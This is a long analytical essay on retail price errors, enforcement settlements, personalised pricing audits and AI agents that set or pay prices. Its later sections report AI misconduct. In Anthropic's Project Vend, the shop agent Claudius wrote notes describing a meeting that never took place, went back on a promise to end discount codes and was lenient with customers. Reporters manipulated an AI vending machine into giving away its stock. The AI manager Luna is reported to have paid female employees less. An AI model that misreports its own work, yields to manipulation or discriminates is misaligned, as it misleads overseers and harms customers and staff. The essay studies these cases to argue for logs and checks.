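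The objection is weaker where one decision can ruin somebody. If Michigan had paid an employee $50 to spend an hour on each of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made alone, it would have spent about $2 million, a tenth of what it later paid in the class action. But 44% of findings were wrong even when staff took part, which suggests the review would have been worth the money only if the employee had the claimant's account and the state collected nothing until she had finished. Showing sub-postmasters the Horizon error logs would have cost the Post Office far less than defending the system, on which it spent more than £100 million, according to Lord Beamish.

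## Making the operator bear the cost of errors

Retailers have to pay workers to replace price labels, but customers bear most of the cost when outdated labels stay up. Governments use fines to make these errors more expensive for retailers, but the fines can be small. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Dollar General's stores in North Carolina failed 47 price inspections. Thirty of these were follow-ups that led to fines totalling $71,500, according to WHQR. The company has more than 1,150 stores in the state, so the fines averaged about $62 a store.

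### What fines cost and what overcharges bring in

North Carolina's justice department estimates that about 1.5 million people shop at those stores each week. If, for illustration, each overpaid by 10 cents a week, the company would collect an extra $7.8 million a year, or 109 times what it paid in fines. In the FTC's four test baskets, the net overcharge was nearly 6 cents per item, so a customer at the tested stores would lose 10 cents on two items. But the FTC chose those stores while building a case, and the average in North Carolina may be much lower.

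The $7.8 million gain also leaves out undercharges. If these offset half of it, the company would still gain about 55 times what it paid in fines. Losing customers could reduce the gain more. If a regular customer brings in $5 of profit a week, losing 30,000 of them, or 2% of the total, for a year would cancel the whole gain. That could easily happen in a city, but it is less likely in a town where the next store is 15 miles away.

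Lawsuits can cost far more than inspections. In March 2026 a New Jersey judge approved a class settlement worth $8.5 million in cash and $6.5 million in discounts, according to Mealey's *Dollar General's Deceptive Pricing Class Settlement Valued At $15M Approved* (2026). The $15 million total is about $720 for each of the chain's stores, or more than 11 years of fines at North Carolina's rate. But a settlement usually comes years after the errors, and a store manager deciding how to use this week's staff hours is unlikely to consider it.

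Comparing fines with wages avoids guessing what customers lose. An extra half-hour of label work a week, at $15 an hour, costs a store $390 a year. A store that expects $62 a year in fines saves money by skipping the work, even if its overcharges and undercharges cancel out.

The worst stores face fines much larger than the average. North Carolina fined a Family Dollar in New Bern $5,000 after finding an error rate of 41.33%, according to Money Talks News' *Dollar General Sued for Overcharging Shoppers*. Inspectors return to failing stores every 60 days, and six fines of that size a year would come to $30,000, enough to pay someone to work on labels for 38 hours a week. A store therefore has a strong financial reason to fix its labels after the first fine, but little reason to do so before. Even so, the Family Dollar in Winston-Salem failed ten follow-up inspections in a row.

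Under New York's pricing law, which FindLaw reproduces, a store whose overcharges exceed 2% of the sample can be fined up to $300 per overcharge, and up to $600 per overcharge at later inspections in the same year. At the New Bern store's error rate, a 300-item check would find 124 overcharges and allow fines of up to $37,200. Officials can also penalise a single large overcharge in a store that otherwise passes. If a store can't correct an overcharge immediately, officials must order it to stop selling the product until the overcharge is corrected.

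The stop-sale order is the cleverest part of the New York law, because the store starts losing money on the product as soon as the order is issued and can end the loss by printing a label. However, the law sets only maximum fines, and the state still found frequent overcharges when it made undercover purchases at Dollar General.

### Rewarding shoppers who report errors

A store that charges $6.19 for a $3.99 carton of eggs usually risks only a $2.20 refund, which leaves it no worse off than if it had charged the right price. In some places the shopper also gets a reward, which makes the error expensive for the store.

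Michigan's scanner law entitles an overcharged shopper to the difference plus a bonus of ten times the difference, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $5. The shopper needs a receipt and has 30 days to tell the store, which then has two days to pay. If it doesn't pay, she can take it to court and recover at least $250, or her actual losses if they are higher, according to Money Talks News. The store may also have to pay as much as $300 towards her lawyer's bill.

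Canada's code is voluntary. Three trade associations support it, and large chains including Walmart Canada, Costco and Loblaw have signed it. According to MoneySense's *Overcharged at checkout?*, the shopper gets a wrongly scanned item free if it costs less than $10, and $10 off a more expensive one. If she buys several of the same item, only the first is free or discounted. The code excludes missing loyalty discounts, goods priced by weight and goods with individual price tags, so it doesn't cover several of the errors that are hardest for shoppers to spot.

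Quebec has its own, similar legal rule for stores that use scanners instead of pricing each item, but the province raised the limit from $10 to $15 in 2025. Massachusetts generally requires food stores to give the first item free if it costs $10 or less and to take $10 off if it costs more, though Kiplinger notes that the remedy depends on the store's pricing system.

The table shows what a shopper would receive beyond a refund of the overcharge, in local dollars:

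| Overcharge | Michigan | Canada's code | Quebec | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 item charged at $1.70 | $4.50 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| $3.99 eggs charged at $6.19 | $5.00 | $3.99 | $3.99 | $3.99 |
| $12 item charged at $13 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 | $10.00 |
| $40 item charged at $45 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $10.00 |

Michigan's formula pays best on cheap goods, which suits a dollar store. A Michigan shopper ends up with the eggs and $1.01 more than she started with, while a shopper under one of the other three schemes gets the eggs free.

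Whether a reward gives the store a reason to prevent errors depends on how many people claim it. Let *d* be the overcharge, *b* the reward and *m* the share of overcharged customers who claim. The store keeps *d* from everyone who doesn't claim and pays *b* to everyone who does, so it loses money overall only if

*m* > *d* ÷ (*d* + *b*).

With a refund and no reward, *b* is zero and the store never loses money by overcharging. For overcharges between 10 and 50 cents, Michigan's bonus is ten times *d*, so the store loses money once more than one in 11 overcharged customers claims it. For the eggs, the $5 cap on the bonus raises that share to about 31%, although more people would notice an error of that size. Under the cautious assumptions used earlier, Dollar General logged about one complaint for every 8,500 overcharges. Refunds at the till may go unrecorded, but a reward would still have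 to increase claims enormously to make ordinary errors unprofitable.

Evidence that rewards reduce errors is thin. The discount chain Five Below recently agreed to pay $179,500 to settle Michigan's allegations about scanner overcharges and missing prices, without admitting wrongdoing. One of the customers to whom Family Dollar refused the diaper offer was also in Michigan. These cases show that overcharges continue despite Michigan's bonus, but not whether there would be more without it. Quebec's increase could be a better test. If larger rewards work, errors on goods costing more than $10 should have fallen since 2025 compared with errors on cheaper goods, for which the reward didn't change.

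Retailers complain that some people treat the rewards as a source of income. Santo Ligotti of the Retail Council of Canada told MoneySense that shoppers scour the shelves for errors and share them online so others can claim before the store fixes the label. He said stores sometimes refuse to pay because "this is people's hobby sometimes".

These hunters do an inspector's job, and they have the most reason to do it where pricing errors are most common. Suppose a hunter can check an item's register price in 15 seconds and earns $5 for each overcharge. In a store that overcharges on 10% of items, she makes $120 an hour. At 2% she makes $24, and at 0.5% only $6, so she costs an accurate store little. The retailers' complaint is stronger when 30 people claim a reward for the same label. A store could fairly pay the full reward only to the first person who reports it, as long as it corrects the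 label within an hour or so. It should also log who claims rewards, because an employee could leave a wrong label up for a friend to find.

### What the states required

Since 2023, several states have used settlements to make the dollar chains change how they work. Dollar General agreed to pay Pennsylvania $1.55 million in December 2025, without admitting liability. None of the money goes directly to customers, according to WFMJ's *Pennsylvania reaches $1.55M settlement over Dollar General pricing errors*. The settlement comes to about $375 per store per year when divided among the company's roughly 900 Pennsylvania stores and the four and a half years of inspections behind the case, slightly less than the cost of the extra half-hour of label work each week.

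The settlement's rules on conduct may matter more. Besides updating labels weekly, the company must train new employees, correct known errors within 24 hours, and carry out at least two unannounced audits a year at each store through its 2027 fiscal year. Each audit covers at least 25 random items, and the store fails if more than 2% of them scan too high, so in a sample of 25 it fails with one overcharge. This is much stricter than Ohio's 2023 order, which tolerates five.

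A store that fails three audits within 12 months must have a full assessment or a comprehensive audit of its shelf tags. But two audits a year, spaced six months apart, can't produce three failures within 12 months. Unless the company audits more often than it has to, or government inspections also count, a store could fail every audit for three years without triggering the full assessment. The agreement, published by Glenside Local (2025), requires at least 60 days between audits, so the company could also schedule them close enough together to fit three into 12 months, but it has no financial reason to do so.

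Colorado's settlement with Dollar General cost the company more per store. The company paid $400,000 for just over 70 stores, or about $5,700 each, after failing 12 of 18 inspections by the attorney general's investigators. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *AG Weiser secures $400k settlement with Dollar General for overcharging customers* (2025), it must also audit all its Colorado stores for three years and send the state the results and its plans for correcting any errors. An official who sees every audit can spot a store that keeps failing. But the company conducts the audits itself, so the state should repeat a few without warning and compare the results.

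Arizona took $300,000 from Family Dollar in penalties and legal fees, and required the company to spend another $300,000 on training and oversight. The 10,000 extra labour hours a year would cost a further $300,000 over two years at $15 an hour. Extra hours address the cause of late labels more directly than a penalty does, but a company could reclassify hours that employees already work, or have one employee handle the labels and the till at the same time. The Arizona Attorney General collects records of how well Family Dollar follows its own pricing procedures, which should help to expose reclassified hours, but detecting double-assigned employees would require the shift schedules.

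Under Ohio's 2024 settlement with Family Dollar, one failed inspection meant telling head office, and two within six months meant doubling the store's internal checks, according to Coupons in the News' *Family Dollar Agrees to Stop Overcharging Customers in $400,000 Settlement* (2024). A third failure triggered the full-store check. These requirements do nothing if stores don't know about them, which the FTC alleges was the case. Besides the internal finding that Ohio stores were not aware of the agreement, Kelley Drye & Warren cite April 2026 audits that found 64 Ohio stores without the required sign at the register.

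The Tribune reported that Family Dollar had 460 stores in Ohio when it settled, so at least about 14% of them had no sign more than two years later. A sign is one of the cheapest things a settlement can require, so a company that hasn't put one up probably hasn't done the more expensive things either. The complaint also alleges that Family Dollar did not fully comply with its settlements in Wisconsin and Arizona. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations when it settled with the FTC.

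### The $63 million Family Dollar order

A federal judge appears to have approved the order that the FTC and 17 states negotiated with Family Dollar. *Did you shop at Family Dollar between 2023 and 2026?* (Richards, 2026) explained on 18 November that claims could open only after a judge approved the settlement. The FTC's case page still listed the case as pending in late November, according to *Family Dollar shoppers would get a claim form within 30 days* (Blessing). But claims were open by 2 December, according to *Family Dollar refunding $40 million back to shoppers for overcharging* (Aljets, 2026). The deadline of 31 May 2027 is exactly 180 days after that date, the longest period the order allows. *Family Dollar Offers 15% Discounts Amid $63M FTC Settlement* (Daily Voice, 2026) dates the approval to mid-November.

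The order provides $40 million for customers who bought anything from the chain between January 2023 and October 2026. Each can claim a $5 Family Dollar gift card, with a limit of four per household, until the money runs out at 8 million cards. They don't need a receipt, which is sensible because few people keep one for three years, but this also means someone who bought a single correctly priced drink gets as much as a weekly customer. If the weekly customer lost 10 cents a visit, she lost about $19.50 over the period, and she can spend her $5 only at the chain that overcharged her.

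Another $20 million is meant to reach customers through two days of 15% discounts, which Family Dollar scheduled for 5 and 6 December. Customers would have to buy about $133 million of eligible goods to save that much. Alabama Public Radio gives the chain's annual revenue as $13 billion, or about $71 million every two days. Unless sales nearly double or the company has to make up any shortfall, the discounts will be worth less than $20 million. The discount also applies to the price charged at the register, even if that price is wrong, so eggs labelled $3.99 that ring up at $6.19 still cost $5.26 after 15% off.

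The remaining $3 million or so goes to the states. The full $63 million is less than two days of the chain's sales. Over the period the refunds cover, it comes to about 13 cents for every $100 that customers spent, assuming steady revenue. If net overcharges were higher than that, Family Dollar gained more from the errors than it paid. The FTC says only that the overcharges came to "millions of dollars", which is too vague to show whether it did.

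The rest of the order covers how the company sets and checks its prices. The interlock is the only part designed to stop late-label overcharges without relying on a customer, auditor or official to find them, and the other terms are easier to evade.

Family Dollar must charge the lowest posted price, refund any overcharge, and explain both rules on a sign at every register. These requirements address complaints that managers refused to honour shelf prices, as well as the missing signs in Ohio. A manager could put up the sign and still insist that a tag is wrong, as the Michigan manager reportedly did, so regulators would learn more by sending shoppers to dispute prices than by checking for signs.

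Two surprise audits a year, by someone who doesn't work at the store, address the risk that employees will approve their own labels. Blessing reports that the audits must be at least three months apart. A manager from a neighbouring store could still phone ahead, or be lenient in the hope of the same treatment later. If the order counts calendar years, the company could audit a store in January and April and not return until September of the following year. After passing its second audit, a store would know that it wouldn't be audited again for months.

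An independent assessor must review the whole programme every year for five years. In Ohio, the company's own staff reportedly found that stores weren't following the settlement nearly two years after it began, so a yearly outside review might have revealed the problem sooner. An assessor who reads training records and visits stores the company suggests could also miss such a problem. She would learn more by choosing 50 stores at random, scanning their shelves and asking the cashiers what the policy is.

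Itemised receipts address discounts that disappear into a total, but a receipt can't show that the shelf price was lower.

The last safeguard responds to inspection results being scattered among state and local agencies. For five years, Family Dollar must report to the FTC and the assessor whenever at least 10% of its stores in any of the 17 states, or 10% nationwide, fail a government inspection within 12 months. This test is demanding if officials inspect every store once using NIST's two-stage method. A store with an error rate of about 1.4% would pass such an inspection about nine times in ten, so a chain where every store had that rate would come close to the 10% threshold.

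But the percentage is of all the company's stores, not just those inspected. If a state has 400 Family Dollar stores and inspects 30, all 30 can fail without reaching 10%. Nationally, about 706 of the chain's 7,061 stores would have to fail within a year. The government's complaint described just over 1,000 inspections at hundreds of stores across the 17 states, Kiplinger reported, so even a very bad year might not produce enough failures. The trigger also becomes harder to reach whenever a state cuts its inspection budget, which benefits the company without it having to do anything. A trigger of, say, 20% of the stores inspected, with a minimum number of inspections, would solve most of this problem.

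### Whether accuracy costs too much

Retailers can reasonably argue that nobody can keep thousands of changing prices perfectly accurate. But the inspection standard allows for a few errors, and a store can time its price changes so that most errors favour the customer.

Other retailers' results suggest that the standard is achievable. In the 2024 national survey, under 2% of supermarket prices were wrong, about half the rate in dollar and discount stores. Warehouse clubs did even better, but they carry relatively few products. Supermarkets are the fairer comparison because they usually carry more products than a dollar store and change prices often, though they also tend to have more staff.

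Differences within a single chain are even harder to blame on the difficulty of the task. When Dollar General audited its 39 Vermont stores in 2022, 24 had error rates of 2% or less. Those stores presumably used much the same registers and label system as the other 15. Family Dollar's failure rate ranged from 19% of inspections in Florida to 83% in Ohio. Officials in the two states may choose stores for inspection differently, but a gap that wide suggests management matters too.

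The other objection is that customers pay for compliance through higher prices. Family Dollar's annual revenue averages about $1.8 million per store. An extra five-hour label shift each week, at $15 an hour, would cost $3,900 a year, or 0.2% of sales. If the company passed on all of it, a $3.99 carton of eggs would cost less than a cent more. Overcharges at the rate Wisconsin found in Dollar General stores add an average of about 6 cents to a $3.99 purchase, so customers there would gain from the extra shift even if it prevented only a fifth of the overcharges.

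The extra shift would probably be a waste where overcharges cost shoppers as little as they did in the food stores of the FTC's 1998 survey. That is a good reason to concentrate penalties and extra work on stores that fail inspections, as North Carolina does. But it doesn't justify leaving those stores alone, because their accurate competitors already cover the cost of label work through their advertised prices, while a store that skips the work can advertise a lower price and charge more at the till.

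## Checking prices that an AI system sets or pays

In a store, an inspector can identify a wrong charge by comparing it with the shelf label, which shows every shopper the same price. Online, software can show each shopper a different price. Suppose a grocery app offers a dozen eggs to one customer at $3.99 and to another at $4.79, then charges each the price it displayed. Both receipts are correct, but neither customer can see the other's price, and an inspector can't learn either price by scanning the label in the store.

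The official definition of a pricing error doesn't help much here. It compares the charge with the lowest price posted or quoted for the item, so a literal reading might make the $4.79 an overcharge. But the definition suits prices that everybody can see, and an inspector with a single account might never see the $3.99.

### Wrong prices and hidden prices

The $6.19 egg price in Butler County was an error because the store displayed one price and charged another. With a hidden price, the company charges the shopper the price it intended and displayed to her, but doesn't tell her that other people saw a different one. Correcting the price file can't fix this, because the file already contains the price the company intended, so the company has to disclose the practice or stop it.

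Software that sets individual prices can also make mistakes. Suppose a company means to give 10% off to anyone who hasn't ordered for a month, but a fault in its records leaves out a customer who qualifies. Her screen and receipt show the same price, but she has paid more than she should have under the company's rule. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs to see the rule and the data about her that it used. The company should record both for every price it shows, so that a reviewer can rerun the rule and check whether it gives the same price.

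### The Instacart study

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two partners tested whether the grocery delivery company Instacart showed different people different prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how researchers guided volunteers over a video call as they chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The five tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores. One group did the test together in a conference room and got much the same results, so differences in location don't explain the price differences.

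About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79.

Some differences didn't affect the charge. In another Washington test, everyone saw the same ketchup priced at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked twice as large to some shoppers as to others.

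The researchers estimated that such gaps could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That estimate is 7% of what Instacart says such a household spends on groceries, so it compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. Most people would lose less. For a box of crackers in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the top price of $4.89 and only 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. The average was about $4.73, so shoppers who saw the top price would pay 16 cents, or 3%, more than average. If Instacart often moved people between price groups, high and low prices would also tend to cancel out over a year. Each test captured a single moment, so the tests can't show whether Instacart did this.

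Instacart replied that ten retailers were running brief, randomised tests that used no personal data, and that most customers saw the standard price. The results are consistent with random assignment, because age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain who paid more. But the analysis covered only 193 people across five tests, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Whether or not the tests were random, they relied on shoppers not noticing. Instacart told retailers in its marketing for Eversight, the pricing software behind the tests, that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". The store might not know about the tests either. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be. A customer who complained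 to Target would have reached a company that hadn't set the price.

On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the study came out, Instacart ended all item price tests. It promised that families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices in different stores. They and food brands can also test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. So a shopper may still pay more than her neighbour because she got a smaller discount. But the promise gives auditors a reference price again. If two accounts see different prices for the same item at the same store and time, Instacart has broken its promise.

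### A matched-account audit

A regulator or consumer group could use the study's method for routine audits. The version below also tests whether price differences depend on personal data or are random.

1. Open 20 pairs of accounts. Give both accounts in a pair the same store, type of device and settings, but have one search mostly for premium brands and the other mostly for bargains. Toss a coin to decide which does which.
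2. Open another 20 pairs in which both accounts behave identically.
3. At an agreed second, have every account add the same 20 items for pickup. Record each item's price, crossed-out price and discount, along with the fees and the total.
4. Repeat the test on several days and at different hours.

The identical pairs show how much prices vary when the shoppers don't differ. Suppose totals often differ within both sets of pairs, but the bargain-hunter gets the lower total in 15 of the 20 test pairs. If prices varied at random, she would get the lower total in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time, so her search history probably affects the price.

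Testing one pair 20 times would be much weaker evidence. Instacart's shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices across the whole basket. An account might stay in its group for weeks, so all 20 results could reflect a single random assignment. For the same reason, 20 items in one basket don't count as 20 separate trials. Repeating the test over several days is still useful because it shows how long an account stays in its group, and therefore whether the price gaps cancel out.

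A small audit can easily miss a rare price. In Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest basket total. The chance that at least one of *n* accounts sees it is

1 − 0.92<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 57% for ten accounts and 95% for 36. Auditors who use volunteers need to recruit more than that. Of the 437 people who sent data to the Instacart researchers, only 193 gave them complete and correct records. Others chose the wrong store or package size, or left items out of their screenshots. At that rate, 36 usable results would require about 82 volunteers.

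The requests have to be simultaneous because prices also change for ordinary reasons. If a grocer changes 4.5% of its prices a day, as Schnucks did, and spreads the changes over 15 hours, two requests made an hour apart for the same 20 items have about a 6% chance of showing a difference unrelated to the shopper.

New accounts also lack years of a real customer's purchases, so an audit that finds equal prices for new accounts can't rule out that the company treats long-standing customers differently. Volunteers with real accounts help fill this gap, but they differ from one another in many ways, so the cause of a price difference is harder to isolate.

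### What disclosure laws let an auditor see

Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell shoppers when they use personal data to set a price. The prescribed notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative objects that companies don't have to say which data they used or whether the data raised the price. An auditor can therefore use the notice to identify which prices to check, but can learn little else from it. The requirement also doesn't cover tests that assign prices at random without personal data, which is how Instacart described its own tests. According to Consumer Reports, the state's attorney general complained in January 2026 that shoppers could reach Instacart's disclosures only by clicking on fine print.

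In August 2026, the FTC proposed a standard for disclosing personalised pricing, which it defines as using personal data to set prices according to what a company thinks an individual will spend (ArentFox Schiff, *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*). Where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, the company should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data involved (Baker McKenzie, *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing*, 2026). Calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead people (Mondaq, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing*, 2026). It would probably be enough to say, truthfully, that the price reflects what the company thinks the customer will pay, based on her past purchases through the same account.

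An auditor can test a statement like that by comparing two accounts with the same purchases but different browsing histories. If past purchases are the only basis for the price, both accounts should see the same one. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) describes a similar example of deception given by the FTC, in which a company presents a price as a loyalty discount but bases it on the customer's disposable income.

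The proposal was still a draft in early December 2026. According to Mondaq's *All Eyes On Personalized Pricing* (2026), it would also leave personalised pricing legal, because the FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

Some states have gone further. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reported that New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July 2026. The ban covers grocers and delivery platforms and lets customers sue. Maryland's ban for food retailers took effect in October, as did a disclosure rule in Connecticut. In November, the New York City Council approved a ban on using personal data to charge people different prices for the same goods, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

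The New York legislature passed a statewide ban on surveillance pricing in June, and the governor had until the end of 2026 to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). According to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026), a store could still send coupons based on what a family usually buys, but couldn't offer a discount to get a shopper to buy an item already in her cart. An auditor could check the rule on cart discounts by leaving the same item in several carts and waiting for an offer. The coupon exception makes audits harder because two members of a loyalty scheme could lawfully pay different prices, so the auditor has to know who has joined and what they have bought.

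Mike Durant, who represents New York's grocers, said his members might drop loyalty programmes because the bill requires stores to offer discounts "uniformly" to eligible customers. The attorney general's office says most programmes could continue. Clearer wording could settle much of that dispute, but a regulator would still need records of which rule and data produced each price to audit the software.

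### Project Vend and its successors

Software can also set prices badly when nobody plans to charge people different amounts. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers by text message, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout.

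Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, and sold some at a loss. It gave away other goods, handed out discount codes to people who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

The customers, who were Anthropic employees, noticed several of these mistakes. One pointed out that Claudius was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, but Claudius kept the price. Another questioned a 25% employee discount when nearly every customer was an employee. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Customers could report a bad price directly to Claudius, but couldn't make a correction last. Most of the errors also favoured the buyer, so customers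 had as little reason to complain as shoppers undercharged at a register.

The shop became profitable in most weeks after Anthropic and Andon Labs changed both the model and the way it worked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report published that December, covers the changes:

| Change | Type of fix | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Better model | Not measured separately |
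| Purchase cost always visible for each item | Better information | Intended to prevent sales at a loss |
| Check of price and delivery time before quoting | Procedure | Higher, more realistic prices |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Tool for a safer procedure | Lower risk of unpaid orders |
| AI "chief executive" to supervise Claudius | Second reviewer | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |

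Anthropic judged that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. The team did not measure that effect separately, because it changed the models and the procedures during the same months. Running the old model with the new procedures would have isolated the effect of the procedures.

The AI chief executive was a poor check on prices. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the chief executive used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. People still had to catch some of the worst mistakes, such as an agreement to fix the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids.

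Customers who try to manipulate an AI system are a harder test of its pricing than honest customers. *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handles pricing and ordering while human attendants greet customers and restock shelves. Fortune (2026) reported that the company runs its shops and cafés with no human decision-makers.

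In April 2026, *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the shop had no price tags and that apparently nobody told the employees what things cost. Customers picked up a telephone beside the checkout and asked Luna, the AI manager. Shoppers, staff and inspectors therefore had no reference price to check Luna's answers against. An inspector could still have two people ask about the same mug a minute apart and compare the answers. But price tags would be a cheaper safeguard than better AI, and would let a customer hold the shop to its price without a recording of the call.

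### Letting an agent do the buying

Consumers can now subscribe to AI agents that shop and pay on their behalf. An agent could also do the checking that people skip, by saving the displayed price of every item, comparing it with the receipt and asking for a refund, even for 45 cents. This could matter a good deal where the law rewards shoppers for reporting errors. With Michigan's bonus, ordinary overcharges would become unprofitable for shops if agents claimed the bonus on just one in ten. In a physical shop, however, an agent can't detect an overcharge without a photograph of the label or some other record of the shelf price.

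Agents working for different owners could also compare prices. If a hundred of them reported the price they were shown for the same eggs at the same moment, their owners would have a permanent version of the matched-account audit. But the owners would have to share what they were buying, and a seller that recognised the agents might show them special prices.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded second-hand goods on behalf of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told their agent beforehand what to buy and sell. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them.

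In parallel runs, the researchers randomly assigned some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less on average, or about 12% of the mean price, and sellers using Opus got $2.68 more. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The owners didn't notice, and rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to what it paid.

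These results show that an owner's satisfaction is poor evidence that her agent got a good price. They come from colleagues haggling over items with no posted price, so they don't measure how often an agent overpays at an ordinary online shop. Newer models may also bargain better.

An owner who stops checking an agent's purchases because the refunds keep arriving could lose more on those purchases than the refunds return. If an agent buys 40 items a week and on 2% of them chooses a product that costs $2 more than an equally good one, its choices cost the owner $1.60 a week. If it also recovers 90% of the overcharges, it would return only about 32 cents a week at the error rates in the FTC's 1998 survey of food stores. In the Dollar General stores where the FTC shopped in 2026, it would return about $2 a week, slightly more than the owner loses.

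### Spending limits, confirmations and logs

A spending limit prevents huge losses but not ordinary overpayment. If a family's groceries usually cost $120 and the limit is $150, the agent can overpay by 25% every week without exceeding it. A limit for each item, such as 10% above the last price paid, would catch more of this overpayment. The agent should also not reveal the limit to sellers. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent said in its first message that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle, so every seller knew the most they could charge it.

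Asking the owner to confirm a purchase works best when she knows something the agent doesn't. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. He would surely have spotted that if asked to confirm, but he would have been less likely to notice a price that was $2.45 too high. A confirmation screen should therefore show the last price paid and the cheapest equivalent. It should ask only about unusual items, because an owner who has to approve 40 items a week will soon approve them all by habit.

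An itemised log should record the price displayed, the discount, the alternatives the agent considered and the final charge. The prices in the log should come from the shop's or payment company's systems, because an agent's own account may be false. In Project Vend, an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop, the agent's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

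Evidence that these controls work for shopping agents is mostly indirect. Anthropic made Claudius check with a person before buying, but didn't compare the results with and without that step. Project Deal offers no comparison either, because everyone had the same budget and nobody could confirm a purchase. A company that sells buying agents could test each control by sending the same shopping lists through agents with and without it, in a dummy shop with planted overcharges and needlessly expensive products. It could also occasionally add an obviously unwanted item, such as a second snowboard, to the confirmation screen and cancel it before payment. If most owners approve the item, the confirmation step isn't protecting them.
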